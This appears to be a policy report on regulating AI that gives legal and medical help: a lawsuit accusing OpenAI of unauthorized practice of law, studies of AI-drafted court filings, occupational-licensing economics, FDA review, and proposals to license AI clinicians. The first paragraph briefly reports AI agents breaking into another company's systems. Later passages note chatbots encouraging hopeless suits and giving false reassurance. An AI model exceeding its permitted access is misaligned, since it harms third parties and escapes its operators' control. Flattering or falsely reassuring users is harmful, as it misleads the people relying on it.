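Nippon replied that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools under product liability law, and that OpenAI had expressed its intent through the way it trained the model. Nippon also cited OpenAI's report on a security incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in the report that the agents were "hyperfocused" and knew certain facts. Kalish thinks this undercuts the description of ChatGPT as a program that only predicts words. The report is weak evidence about Dela Torre's case because it concerns other models in a later test. But Kalish is right that OpenAI wants credit for a tool that "advances access to justice" while denying that the tool has any legal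 skill.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon's lawsuit against OpenAI is really about product design. It contends that whether a system provides legal information or engages in unauthorized practice depends on what the company built it to do, regardless of its accuracy or any disclaimer. Under this approach, a court could ask whether OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT to stop when a user uploads a letter saying that her case is closed. However, Nippon did not bring a product liability claim, so the judge may never consider the question.

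The case was still pending on October 9, when Kalish's article appeared, and no ruling on the motion had been reported by early December 2026.

### The corporate law that Nippon did not use

Illinois has two laws against the unauthorized practice of law. Nippon relied on the Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s and under which "no person" may practice as a lawyer without a license. It did not rely on the *Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act* (1917), which Kalish calls the obvious fit.

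The two laws had different purposes. In the early and mid-1800s many states let almost anyone practice law, and those that did not were trying to protect clients from incompetent representatives. By the end of the century corporations had begun doing legal work without lawyers, and established lawyers faced much stronger competition. The 1917 act forbids a corporation to practice law or "to render or furnish legal services or advice." It protected the public from companies with divided loyalties and lawyers from corporate competition.

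OpenAI's best argument would matter much less under the 1917 act, because a court would only have to decide whether OpenAI, a corporation, furnished legal advice through ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT is a person or has legal skill. The Attorney Act could still apply to OpenAI, because under Illinois's general rules for reading statutes, "person" includes corporations. But the Attorney Act also refers to lawyers who obtain a license and to someone "holding himself or herself out" as one, so OpenAI could argue that the legislature had human beings in mind.

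Nippon may have had practical reasons for choosing the Attorney Act over the 1917 act. The Illinois Attorney Act provides for court orders, actual damages and a civil penalty of up to $5,000, which goes to a foundation that funds legal aid. The 1917 act makes a violation a misdemeanor, which is less useful to a company seeking $10.3 million. It also has an exception for corporations not organized for profit, which OpenAI's nonprofit parent, also sued by Nippon, would probably invoke.

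If the judge rules that the Attorney Act covers only people, the state or another plaintiff could still use the 1917 corporate law against OpenAI. That law also matters to AI law firms, because under it a corporation cannot defend itself by showing that the employee who did the work was a licensed lawyer. Hartford HealthCare and Morgan Stanley can use AI under the licenses of their staff or firm, but OpenAI could not become a lawful legal adviser in Illinois just by hiring lawyers.

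### OpenAI's rule and New York's bill

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI adopted its rule against tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional. Its earlier rules had already barred developers who built products on its models from offering tailored legal advice unless a qualified person reviewed it. Nippon therefore overstates the change when it treats the late date as evidence that OpenAI had tolerated unlicensed practice until then. When some news reports described the new wording as a ban, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied that the model's behavior had not changed.

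His reply helps to explain the rule, which is a condition on users. A person violates it by using ChatGPT to advise somebody else without involving a professional. Someone asking about her own lawsuit is not clearly providing advice to anyone, and the chatbot still answers her. The rule therefore gives OpenAI a defense but leaves in place the service that Nippon complains about. A company that wanted to prevent such advice would have to train the model to withhold it.

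New York's chatbot bill would weaken that defense. *Containment and Counsel*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists an amended version, S. 7263A, as the "AI Impersonation Bill," but the bill as introduced also covers professional advice, including legal advice, from chatbots that don't pretend to be professionals. Some state laws on AI clinicians cover only impersonation. The New York bill would let people sue the operator for their losses, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. A notice that the user is talking to a machine would not protect the operator.

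Under this bill, a court would ask whether a human could lawfully have done what the chatbot did, so the argument that ChatGPT is not a person would fail. This is a sensible way to close a loophole, but the test for humans is itself vague. Lawyers can disagree about whether telling a tenant that his notice to leave looks too short is information or advice, and an operator facing millions of such questions would probably train its chatbot to refuse most of them. The operator could not solve the problem by applying for a license, since New York does not license companies like OpenAI to practice law.

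The bill as introduced also exempts developers that license their technology to others. If a housing charity put a chatbot on its website, the charity would be liable for bad advice but the company that built the model would not, even though the charity is far less able to test the model.

### How many court filings AI now writes

The best counts of people who go to court without a lawyer come from federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that for nearly two decades these pro se litigants took part in about 11% of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of cases with a pro se litigant rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number in which everyone had a lawyer stayed roughly flat.

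To test whether AI was involved, they ran a random sample of 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025, and 18% (36 of 200) of those from early 2026. With a sample that small, the true figure for 2026 could easily be five points higher or lower.

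Kalish gives 18% as the share for filings by people without lawyers, but the sample also included lawyers' complaints. The sample came from an archive built from documents that lawyers, journalists and researchers upload as they read them, so it underrepresents complaints from people representing themselves. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the share for their filings is higher than 18%.

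*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined pro se complaints directly, in civil rights cases and a group of other statutory cases. It measured stylistic features typical of AI writing and set its threshold using complaints from before generative AI became available. After subtracting the share that this threshold would have flagged even without AI use, it attributed 13.9% of recent complaints, excluding those on standard court forms, to AI. Both methods can miss text that a person has rewritten, and neither detects when a chatbot only supplied the legal theory.

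Neither study proves that AI caused the rise in self-representation. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy neglected other explanations, such as rising household debt and reduced federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights laws. It also objects that AI detectors can wrongly flag text by people who write English as a second language, and that the accuracy study Shah and Levy cited had not tested Pangram on legal text.

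The objection to the detector is the weaker one, because the detector was tested on 800 older complaints, which are legal text, and wrongly flagged only one. The data also fit the debt explanation poorly. People who fall behind on their bills are usually defendants, but the number of federal cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Almost all the growth came from people who chose to sue. The government's retreat could explain some of that growth, since people may be bringing cases that an agency would once have brought for them.

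Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used as a comparison group prisoners, who file many cases without lawyers but generally have little access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation outside prison rose 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions by fiscal 2025, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison rules out changes that affected both groups, such as a court becoming friendlier to people without lawyers, but not changes that affected only people outside prison, such as rising debt. AI is probably the largest cause of the increase.

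### Companies that work under a legal license

Some companies accept the licensing rules instead of arguing that they do not apply. This is easier in England and Wales, where anyone may give most kinds of legal advice and the law reserves only a short list of activities, including the conduct of litigation, for authorized people. Garfield AI helps small businesses and individuals recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. Its software writes letters to the debtor, starting at £2, and prepares the court papers.

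The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, authorized Garfield in spring 2025 and described it as the first AI-driven firm it had approved. The regulator asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented facts. Garfield's system may not propose case law, which would have prevented an error like the false *Carr* citation, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces. One of the founders, the litigator Philip Young, said he would check every document at first and only a sample later, much as Doctronic planned to do with prescriptions in Utah. The regulator did not publish a standard the system must meet before that change.

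In January 2021 Arizona became the first state to abolish its ban on law firms with non-lawyer owners. Such a firm, called an alternative business structure, needs a license from the state supreme court and must appoint an Arizona lawyer to oversee its compliance with the rules. A committee reviews the owners' backgrounds, the firm's governance and the protections for its lawyers' independence, but does not test the firm's software. The state had licensed 136 of these firms by April 2025, according to a Stanford study. Licensed firms include an arm of the accounting firm KPMG and, since September 2025, Eudia Counsel, which belongs to the AI company Eudia and works for large corporations.

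Utah's supreme court started its legal sandbox in August 2020, years before the separate state program that approved Doctronic. It lets approved companies try outside ownership and services from people or software without a law license. Rasa Legal, for example, uses software to tell people whether they can clear their criminal records. The court's innovation office assessed the chance that customers would get a wrong result, fail to use a legal right because of bad advice, or buy services they didn't need. Companies then had to report data on their services and any complaints, and riskier services faced more checking.

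Utah's approach comes closest to examining the advice itself, because it measures what happened to customers. According to the same Stanford study, the number of participants in its sandbox fell from 39 to 11 by spring 2025, after the court began requiring companies to show how they would reach people who lack legal help. The sandbox is due to end in August 2027.

Elsewhere, AI companies pair their software with an ordinary law firm that lawyers own. Norm Ai, which makes compliance software, announced the law firm Norm Law in November 2025, along with a $50 million investment from funds run by Blackstone. Crosby, another such firm, reviews business contracts. These firms' lawyers sign off on the work under their existing licenses, so no regulator has to approve the arrangement in advance.

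Harvey, the best-known legal AI company, says it will sell to law firms and not become one. That way it doesn't compete with its customers or fall under the rules on law firm ownership. The lawyer who uses Harvey is responsible for the result. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, include a separate guideline on verifying AI-assisted work.

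| Company | Legal permission | Responsible lawyer | What the regulator examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield AI | Authorization as an English law firm | Named solicitors at the firm | Quality checks, confidentiality, conflicts and invented facts |
| Eudia Counsel | Arizona license for a firm with outside owners | The firm's own lawyers, with one in charge of compliance | Owners, governance and lawyers' independence |
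| Rasa Legal | Place in Utah's legal sandbox | The company's lawyers, though the sandbox allows some work without one | Risk of harm to customers, then results and complaints |
| Norm Law and Crosby | Lawyers' existing licenses | The lawyers who approve the work | Nothing about the software |
| Harvey | None | The customer's lawyer | Nothing |

The lawyer's check has to be a real one. Zhang and colleagues report that when the testing company Vals AI ran a benchmark of long legal tasks designed by Harvey in October 2026, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of them. Full marks on every part of a task is a demanding standard, and a draft that falls short can still save hours. But a lawyer who signs such drafts without reading them closely would often be signing a mistake. (The three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes legal benchmarks of its own, though not this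 one.)

### People without lawyers, their opponents and the courts

Most people who use ChatGPT for a legal problem would otherwise get no help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. In the federal figures, the number of cases with lawyers on both sides held steady while the number in which at least one side had no lawyer rose. This suggests that chatbots have brought new people to court more than they have taken clients from lawyers.

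The new cases also seem to be about as good as the old ones. Shah and Levy looked at pro se cases that ended within 180 days of filing. Judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterward, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and losses fell from 19% to 13%. The number of settlements rose from around 390 a quarter to more than 900. If the extra settlements were worth having, several hundred more people a quarter got something from a court system they might otherwise have avoided.

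Most of the extra plaintiffs still got nothing. Dismissals within 180 days rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500 a quarter, and outright wins stayed below 1%. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites an earlier study in which plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Those who lose have paid a $405 filing fee, unless the court waived it, and have often spent months on the case. A chatbot that encourages a hopeless case therefore harms its user, and Dela Torre also lost a lawyer who had told her the truth.

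Chatbot-drafted filings also cost the opposing side money. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns companies to expect more frivolous or defective lawsuits, as Nippon's experience suggests. An insurer can absorb $300,000 more easily than a small landlord or a former spouse could. AI has largely removed the effort of writing 44 motions, which used to limit how much trouble one angry person could cause.

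Judges have the same problem on a larger scale. In the 54 districts with full records, the number of docket entries per court from the first 180 days of pro se cases had risen 158% by the second quarter of 2025, partly because each case had more entries. Entries per case also rose 23% when both sides had lawyers, so people without lawyers account for only part of the extra load. Cases did not take longer to finish, but Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990.

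These figures leave out the courts where cheap advice might do the most good. State courts hear more than 90% of American civil cases, including most debt collection suits. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that, where data existed, more than 70% of debt suits ended in a default judgment, often because the person being sued never answered. Filing an answer form that a chatbot filled in with one mistake is still better than not answering and losing automatically. A wrong answer from a chatbot is much more dangerous when the user has a binding settlement or could miss a deadline because of it.

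## Evidence on whether licensing keeps new companies out

Economists have spent decades testing the complaint that licenses protect the people who hold them from competition, mostly by studying human workers. They compare places that license an occupation with places that don't, or look at what happened when a rule changed. Evidence on medical devices is closer to the situation of AI companies, and there is a little evidence on AI itself.

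### Pay, prices and quality in licensed occupations

Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, used a national survey in which 29% of employees held a government license for their work. Licensing was associated with about 18% higher wages. Newer work suggests 18% is near the top of the range. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, combined surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earned 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers, depending on the method.

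Licensed workers may earn more because they are better at their jobs, so higher pay doesn't prove that licenses keep competitors out. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gives more direct evidence on entry. It found that a license requirement lowers the chance that a worker moves into an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2019) looked at occupations that some states license and others don't. It found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment, and estimated that licensing lowered the total benefit workers and customers get from the occupation by 12%.

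The best evidence on prices and quality comes from an online platform where people hire electricians, painters and other home-service workers. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) found that customers paid more attention to a worker's reviews than to a verified license. Farronato and colleagues could separate the effects of reviews and licenses in their 2020 working paper because the platform displayed a license only after checking it, so customers saw the same worker both with and without one. Across states, stricter rules for the same trade were associated with fewer competing bids and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the platform again.

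Another study of an online platform, published in 2023 by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, measured how often workers accepted a customer's request. When a state began to license pool contractors, the acceptance rate fell by 10.2 percentage points, and the drop lasted two years. In a comparison of neighboring counties across state borders, licensing a task reduced the acceptance rate by 13.9 points, or about a quarter.

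Customer ratings are a weak measure of safety. A homeowner can tell whether an electrician was polite and on time but may not find out about bad wiring for years. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem because it also uses data on how people drove. Uber mostly assigns the nearest driver, so passengers got licensed or unlicensed drivers more or less by chance. The study compared trips in New York City, which licenses drivers, with trips in New Jersey, and examined Houston before and after the city loosened its rules. It found no consistent evidence that licensing helped passengers. Houston's new drivers differed markedly in age and experience from those who had held licenses, but they got similar ratings and drove in much the same way.

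Licensing may also favor larger firms. In *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026) found less self-employment and more employees per business in licensed industries, and no general gain in customer ratings. Larger firms can spread compliance costs over more staff, which is one reason to expect AI start-ups to work through hospitals and brokerages rather than compete with them.

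### The first medical device of its kind

A new company could wait longer for permission because its technology is unfamiliar, because the company itself is unfamiliar, or because nobody has decided how to judge that type of product. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, tried to separate these explanations using 847 high-risk devices submitted between 1977 and 2007 and approved through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. The FDA sorts these devices into narrow categories, such as drug-coated stents. The first device in a category took 7.2 months (34%) longer to approve than the first device submitted after that approval. Among drugs, later ones waited slightly longer than the first.

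The delay remained after Stern accounted for how many approvals each company already had, so inexperience doesn't explain it. Unfamiliar technology doesn't seem to explain it either. Some heart devices were first in their category but used technology the FDA had already approved in another category. They still waited about five months longer, while being the first to use a technology added no measurable delay. This test covered only 183 devices, so it could have missed a small effect.

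Whether the FDA had published its criteria did seem to matter. After the agency issued guidance on what an application should contain, approval times for that type of device fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. The average for drug-coated stents, for example, went from 15.4 months to 8.8. However, there were only 15 approvals after guidance in the four groups of heart devices that Stern described. The FDA also tends to write guidance once it has reviewed several similar products, so some of the improvement probably came from the agency's experience with them.

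The first company therefore pays for what the regulator learns, and its competitors benefit. Stern estimated that the delay added over 7% to the cost of about $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. Companies short of money were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same pattern for small firms.

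Another chapter of Stern's dissertation gives evidence that incumbents do not always try to block newcomers. Outside experts who advise the FDA were 18% more likely to vote for a new device if they had financial ties to industry. The difference came from experts with ties to a competitor of the applicant. Stern suggests that they were making it easier for similar products to win approval later.

Stern's figures don't apply directly to AI devices, because only 17 of the 1,430 that the FDA had authorized by the end of 2025 went through premarket approval. But her explanation probably applies to products without a predicate. UpDoc avoided the problem by presenting its insulin app as a kind of calculator. Limbic's AI therapist fits no established category, so Limbic may have to help the FDA work out what evidence such a product needs. The next company would then know this from the start.

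*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studies what happened when the FDA loosened its requirements for some established types of device but not others. The quantity and quality of new technology rose, most of all among small firms and those with little regulatory experience. More firms entered the market, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably rise, perhaps because companies with less regulatory protection were more exposed to lawsuits. The FDA already understood these types of device well, so the result better supports relaxing review of familiar kinds of AI product, such as another scan-reading program, than of new kinds, such as the first AI therapist.

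### Who holds the AI clearances

If the FDA's process kept new companies out, most AI devices on its list should come from established companies. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) sorts all 1,430 AI devices the FDA authorized through 2025 by type of manufacturer.

| Type of maker | Makers | Devices | Share of devices | Devices per maker | Share in radiology |
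|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 474 | 928 | 64.9% | 2.0 | 71.8% |
| Large incumbents | 70 | 385 | 26.9% | 5.5 | 93.0% |
| Small and mid-sized firms | 27 | 104 | 7.3% | 3.9 | 64.4% |
| Technology companies | 5 | 13 | 0.9% | 2.6 | 23.1% |

Start-ups hold almost two-thirds of the authorizations, which is evidence against the claim that review shuts them out. They have also entered more fields than the incumbents, which mostly add software to the scanners they already sell. But the start-up category is broad. It includes any company founded since 2010 that is still at an early stage or has not gone public, and Lee and Youn classified most of the smaller makers by founding year and name.

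The largest companies are still well ahead of any single rival. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* lists 130 devices for GE HealthCare, 95 for Siemens Healthineers and 58 for Philips in early 2026, together nearly a fifth of the total. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counts 183 makers that received a single clearance that year and nine that received four or more.

The list leaves out companies that gave up before they filed, and Rogers's results suggest that there are some. It also counts permissions, not sales. A hospital with GE scanners may find it easier to buy GE's software than to connect better software from a start-up, and changing the FDA's rules would not alter that.

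### Licensing and the use of AI

No published study appears to have directly measured how licensing rules affect the adoption of AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2026 that licensing could slow it, partly because licensing discourages people from starting businesses and new businesses often introduce new technology. It cites research on robots suggesting that looser licensing could offset more than 90% of the harm automation did to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. That research concerns displaced workers changing jobs, so it is weak evidence on whether a clinic will buy an AI system.

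Law offers some indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the largest law firms' revenue rose 13% in 2025 with almost no change in billable hours, while demand grew faster at cheaper firms. Firms with lower revenue per lawyer also reported using AI more extensively. AI may therefore be helping cheaper licensed firms compete with expensive ones without any change in the rules. However, much of the move toward cheaper firms began before generative AI.

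### Buying a licensed company

A company without a license can sometimes buy a company that has one. SoFi, an online lender, received preliminary approval in 2020 to open a new national bank, but decided to buy Golden Pacific, a small California bank, for about $22 million and completed the purchase in early 2022. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, allowed SmartBiz, which arranges small-business loans online, to buy CenTrust Bank in Illinois.

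Anyone who wants control of a bank must notify federal regulators, who look at the buyer's finances, competence and integrity. A company that will own a bank normally needs the Federal Reserve's approval too. Regulators can attach conditions. The OCC, for instance, required SoFi's bank to get the OCC's consent before offering cryptocurrency services.

SoFi later bought a brokerage, Composer Securities, for its trading tool. A brokerage must apply to FINRA at least 30 days before anyone acquires a quarter or more of it, and FINRA considers the new owner's record, the firm's funding and its plans for supervision. SoFi already had a brokerage, so it bought Composer more for its product and customers than for its permission to operate.

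Medical devices get much less scrutiny when they change hands. Becker's ASC's *10 companies with the most FDA-cleared AI medical devices* lists nine devices from Zebra Medical Vision, an AI company that the X-ray maker Nanox bought in 2021. A buyer can keep selling cleared devices without a new submission. It could also cut the staff who check for errors without the FDA reviewing that decision in advance.

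Law firms and medical practices are the hardest licensed businesses for an AI company to buy. Outside Arizona, an AI company generally can't own an American law firm, and many states restrict companies from owning medical practices. AI companies in medicine often contract with a doctor-owned practice instead.

Companies with enough money can enter finance by buying a bank that already has a license, which weakens the claim that licensing keeps new companies out. But a start-up with $2 million can't buy a bank, and a license is still valuable to the incumbent selling it if newcomers can't get one quickly any other way.

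### "Same activity, same rules"

Incumbents often say that companies doing the same thing should follow the same rules. Robinhood's complaint about AI platforms that give investment advice is one example. A chatbot company that avoids a registered adviser's duties has lower costs and is harder to hold to account. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who wrote a book on licensing boards, points out in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that the authorities can stop an unlicensed person who drafts contracts, but that it is unclear whom they should pursue when an AI does it.

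The incumbents are right about the difference in costs. Their case is weaker if they mean that the costs buy quality, because the studies of home services and Uber drivers found little sign of it. They also tend to leave out that licensed workers earn more than similar people without a license. However, these studies mostly measured entry requirements, such as training, exams and fees, and provide almost no evidence on the duties that apply afterward. I would not expect a customer's star rating to reflect the value of a firm's duty to compensate her for negligent advice. The case for equal treatment is therefore strongest for liability and record-keeping, and weakest for entry requirements.

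Entrants reply that many of the costs reflect old ways of working, as the requirements for a brake pedal and a warning triangle do. Stern's results partly support the entrants, since whoever came first waited longer, even when the technology was familiar. But the results suggest that regulators should fix this by publishing what they want to see, which an exemption would not do. Rogers's results help the entrants more, because lighter rules did bring in more small firms. The makeup of the FDA's list suggests that the heavier rules had reduced the number of newcomers without excluding them.

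Stern's findings are also least relevant to the companies with the most at stake, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A seven-month delay can ruin a start-up that is running out of money, but these companies raise billions of dollars and can afford to wait.

### Where workers and software differ

Some findings about licensed workers probably don't apply to software. Licensing raises pay partly by limiting how many people can do a job, but a company can run as many copies of a licensed program as customers want. If licensing makes AI services expensive, it will be because few companies are licensed, so the number of competitors matters more than the amount of labor.

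The studies of workers may understate the barrier in other ways. *Remote Work Disrupts State Occupational Licensing* (2025) estimates that 35% of state-licensed workers could deliver their services remotely, and that those services are worth $1.6 trillion. An AI company can deliver nearly all of its services remotely, so it has to deal with the rules of every state where it has customers, while a local dentist needs only one license.

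The comparison is weakest on safety. Houston's new drivers were about as safe as the old ones, but one driver's mistakes endangered only the people nearby. Cars in a robotaxi fleet run much the same software, so one fault can affect them all. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, the company had to correct the fault across its fleet.

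## Proposals to license the AI system itself

Doctronic's first renewals depended on a doctor's license, UpDoc's clearance depended on its similarity to an older app, and Waymo's federal certification depended on the car's equipment. Regulators, lawmakers and medical researchers have proposed authorizing AI more directly, by testing how well it does a job and authorizing it for that job if it passes. The American versions are still proposals. Britain has passed a law but has not yet put most of it into effect.

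### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on August 18, 2026, is a discussion paper on devices that use AI that generates text, speech or images. It is neither policy nor a draft of one, and the agency left open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take years. The FDA also began its work on AI devices in general with a 2019 discussion paper, and the main guidance came years later.

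The FDA would judge risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, ranging from giving information, to telling the user what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. In the agency's examples, described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high-risk, even though the software only gives information in both cases. When software acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

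Under the grid, the FDA would look at the substance of an answer, so a company could not make it less directive by adding "talk to your doctor." Software for patients could rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients can't check the output. But the grid applies only to medical devices, and Covington notes that the FDA did not explain which generative AI products count as devices. The maker of a general chatbot could still argue that its product is not a device.

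For the products it does cover, the FDA drew on how physicians train and qualify. Software that accepts any question can't be tested on every possible one, just as doctors aren't tested on every case they might meet. The agency would therefore start with benchmarking, which means running many test cases through the product as patients will use it, not just through the language model inside. The paper lists ten abilities to choose from, including recognizing an emergency, refusing requests outside the product's purpose, calculating doses by weight, asking the right follow-up questions, and working equally well for people with different accents.

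Testers would check whether the software gathers the right information. Utah could not learn this from how often doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI. Testers would also measure how long the software takes to recommend urgent care during a conversation, and whether it reassures people too much. Scott Winters says ChatGPT failed in this way over his dizzy spells.

The next stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods. A company could run the software on past patients' data, run it alongside real care with its answers hidden, test it with actors playing patients, or ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases. The fifth and most demanding method is a prospective study, which follows patients from the start. The FDA would ask for more evidence for products higher on the grid, and many products could avoid a prospective study.

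The comment period closed on October 19, and the FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes but warned that a badly calibrated framework could discourage investment. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the companies that build these tools to be responsible for their safety and performance. Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

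Innolitics, which helps companies get FDA clearance, most wants the agency to accept less evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the model and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. The argument is good for errors that do little harm and show up quickly, but much weaker for advice about chest pain, because monitoring would reveal the mistake only after a patient had stayed home instead of seeking care.

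### Competency standards for driving software

NHTSA could not hold Zoox's software to a standard of safe driving because no such standard existed. On March 10, 2026, the agency announced that it was starting to write one, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In *SAE ATS Keynote*, a speech he gave on the day of the Zoox decision, Morrison asked, "how do we know if an AV is a safe driver?"

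NHTSA's partner is an affiliate of SAE, the engineering society that sets many of the car industry's technical standards. Their consortium is supposed to produce competency standards within a year and finish its work within three. NHTSA would then have to turn the results into a federal rule. The agency expects to introduce its first standards for driving software by January 2029, according to Newsquawk's *US NHTSA says it expects to introduce its first federal safety standards*.

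Federal law makes it hard to write a driving test for an AI system. A motor vehicle standard has to be objective, and Morrison calls for tests that anyone can repeat. Stopping distances are easy to test this way, but driving is harder. NHTSA might have a child-sized dummy move out from behind a parked van when the car is 60 feet away and require the car to stop. But a company that knows the distance, the speed and the van can train its software to pass without teaching it much about other streets. Testers could vary the details at random, but then two laboratories might get different results for the same car.

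Human driving tests also do not measure a person's skill in every situation, as a release from an SAE consortium, reprinted by AI Online, points out. Examiners accept this because a person who can handle one crossing can usually handle the next, which is less safe to assume of software.

The main alternative is a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe in the conditions where it will operate. A United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026 uses this approach. The United States voted for it, but Morrison says it is not specific enough for American rules. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes a draft House bill, the BUILD 250 Act, that would require makers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A safety case can cover far more situations than a fixed set of tests, but the company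 chooses the argument, and the agency needs staff who can find its flaws.

Even a finished NHTSA standard would differ from a driver's license, because under self-certification Tesla or Waymo would run the tests and declare that the vehicle had passed. But a company that wrongly certified its software's driving would be breaking federal law, which does not currently require any certification of driving ability.

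### The company that answers for the driving in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. The government must also write safety principles that aim for the standard of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

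Each authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity," a company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. This will usually be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must have a good reputation and the money and ability to do the job. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat commits no offense. The government can instead fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorization. Hiding safety information from the government is a crime, for which senior managers can also be prosecuted. When nobody in the vehicle can take over, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey.

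The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, because much of the Act depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 it decided to bring forward permits for pilot taxi and bus services to spring 2026. Under the full system, Tesla would need approval before selling a car as self-driving in Britain, and a dispute like the one between NHTSA and Tesla over the Cybercab's certification would happen before the first ride.

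### A bill to make AI a prescriber

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced that January, would add AI to the practitioners whose prescriptions pharmacists may fill under federal law. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, a state statute must authorize the AI to prescribe the drug, and the FDA must have cleared, approved or otherwise authorized the AI.

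Doctronic would probably fail both of the bill's requirements, because it operates under a contract with state agencies rather than a statute, and it has no FDA clearance.

The bill does not require the AI to pass a test of prescribing. A 510(k) clearance would satisfy the federal condition, so a company could qualify partly by showing that its product resembles an older device. The bill also does not address supervision, updates or liability, which states could choose to regulate. An earlier version dates from 2023. The new one went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still there when Eric Bressman discussed it for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, in connection with Utah's pilot.

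### Licensing clinical AI as a clinician

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman et al., 2025) proposes licensing generative AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the AI would pass a version of the national board exams and then do a "residency," a period of supervised work in approved health systems. Its license would specify what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could then restrict the AI further, as hospitals already do with surgeons.

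Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in April 2026 for AI that works without constant supervision. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and then treat a set number of patients while clinicians review its cases. Its first license might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The license would last one or two years. Congress would create a federal office, funded by developers' fees, to issue it, and states would have to recognize it.

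Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard also want oversight that resembles the training and certification of clinicians (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Google would benefit from rules that suit general models, but academics with less at stake have made similar proposals.

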